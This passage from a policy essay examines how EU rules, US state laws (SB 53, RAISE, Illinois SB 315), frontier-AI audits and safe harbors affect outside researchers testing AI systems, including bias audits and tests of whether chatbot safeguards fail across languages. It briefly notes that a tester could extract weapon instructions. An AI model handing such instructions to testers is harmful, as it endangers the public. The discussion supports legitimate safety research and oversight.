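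The article has a separate rule for data that anyone can see on a platform. Researchers at nonprofits can use it too, and they don't need the regulator's approval first. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for several violations, including obstructing this kind of access. The Commission objected partly to terms of service that barred eligible researchers from collecting public data by automated means. An AI company faces no comparable penalty for breaking a promise unless a law makes the promise binding.

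The article has two serious limits for AI research. It covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates the chatbot, or a search feature within it, as a very large service. It also gives researchers access to data that a company already holds, but doesn't clearly give them a right to send new inputs. Records of real conversations might show whether people who write in different dialects get different answers, but they wouldn't contain the matched résumés that Study A needs. These conversations are also private, so any request for them would be hard to justify.

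Stanford HAI cites the EU's rules for social media as proof that lawmakers can protect independent research. Under similar rules for AI, a regulator could approve researchers to test a company's system, and the company could not close their accounts over an approved study. A bias auditor turned down by the company could apply to the regulator instead.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer uses outside parties to assess that risk, and the developer's report on a new model must describe how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply while giving outsiders very little access, as long as it described the arrangement truthfully.

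The law also requires the state to create a way for companies and the public to report critical safety incidents. Outside researchers could use it to report serious problems, but the definition of an incident is narrow. It covers harms such as deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model. A biased hiring chatbot or a safeguard that fails in one language wouldn't normally qualify. The law protects certain employees who report dangers, but not researchers whose only tie to the company is an account.

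New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Researchers could use these reports to decide where to look for problems, but the act doesn't give them permission to test a model.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

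Requiring a developer to hire an auditor does not give anyone else the right to test its systems. Suppose a developer pays for a thorough audit under the Illinois law. The auditors might examine its security, interview its staff and confirm that it followed its safety framework. The developer could close the accounts behind Studies A and B that same day without affecting the audit. The audit would not change any of the three costs in the student's calculation.

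A right to test would let thousands of people choose their own questions, but they would see only the public product. They couldn't learn whether a thief could steal the model's weights or whether managers had ignored a warning.

### The best case for audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a strong case that outside testing of public products isn't enough. A company may use a dangerous model internally before any outsider can use it, and some details, such as how the company protects its model weights, have to stay secret. The paper argues that a company shouldn't check its own work, and that auditors with confidential access can tell the public whether its claims are true.

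The paper compares this with fields such as corporate accounting and product testing, where outsiders already inspect confidential information. An auditor would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how managers make decisions. The auditor would also state when the audit's conclusions expire, because a model update could make them wrong within days.

The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence a reader should place in an audit. They range from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they can rule out significant deception by the company. The paper treats the lowest level as the best of current practice and recommends that the most advanced developers reach the second soon. It describes the top two as not yet feasible.

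Several people who wrote the paper work for organizations that evaluate AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they could benefit if audits became more common. To address conflicts of interest, the paper calls for auditors to disclose financial ties, for waiting periods when people move between auditing and industry, and for a body that could discipline bad auditors. It also recommends exploring ways to pay auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit.

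Brundage and colleagues call public assessments valuable and don't present audits as a substitute for independent research. They recommend a "targeted" safe harbor for both auditors and good-faith safety researchers, on the condition that they follow established best practices. That condition seems reasonable for a professional firm, but an artist or a student may not know those practices, so the rules would have to be short and public.

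Audits of this kind could easily overlook bias. The paper's four categories are deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social effects such as addiction. Discrimination could count as unintended behavior, but an auditor with limited time might spend it on cyberattacks and stolen weights. If lawmakers want audits to cover unequal treatment, the law should name it and require tests on matched cases. Auditors could also publish their method so that outsiders could repeat part of the audit on the public product.

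### Objections to safe harbors

A company can rewrite its promise, which weakens it, but a published promise can still protect a researcher even if she never sues to enforce it. If a company has announced that testing is authorized, it will struggle to convince a judge that the same testing was unauthorized access under the CFAA. Anthropic's bounty policy also keeps older reports under the rules that applied when researchers submitted them, a simple protection that other companies could copy.

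Promises about accounts are harder to enforce. A phrase like "all reasonable efforts" leaves room for excuses, and few researchers would go to court over a $500 balance. The main checks may be the company's reputation and regulators who punish businesses for misleading the public. If a company published how many research appeals it received, what share succeeded and how long they took, people could more easily see whether it kept its promises.

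The worry that people will abuse a safe harbor is more serious. Klyman and colleagues respond too confidently that "safety testing does not entail additional safety risks", because a tester who obtains instructions for a weapon can leak them. Their better argument is that a safe harbor protects only people who follow strict rules, so someone who extracts dangerous information and never reports it is not protected.

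Under a safe harbor, the company can also keep the chatbot's refusals and filters in place while leaving the researcher's account open, which is what Study B needs. But the company gives up the chance to immediately stop a malicious user who has registered as a researcher. It could limit this danger by excluding the most hazardous biological questions and capping the number of requests.

Companies also object to the cost. If researchers registered 2,000 studies a year with a large developer and each took three hours of staff time, including appeals, the work would take 6,000 hours, or about three full-time employees. The expense would be a greater burden for a small developer, which might prefer to share an outside reviewer with others. Bias audits should be among the easiest studies to review, because an employee who sees 1,000 pairs of résumés that differ only in the name can tell fairly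 quickly what the researcher is doing.
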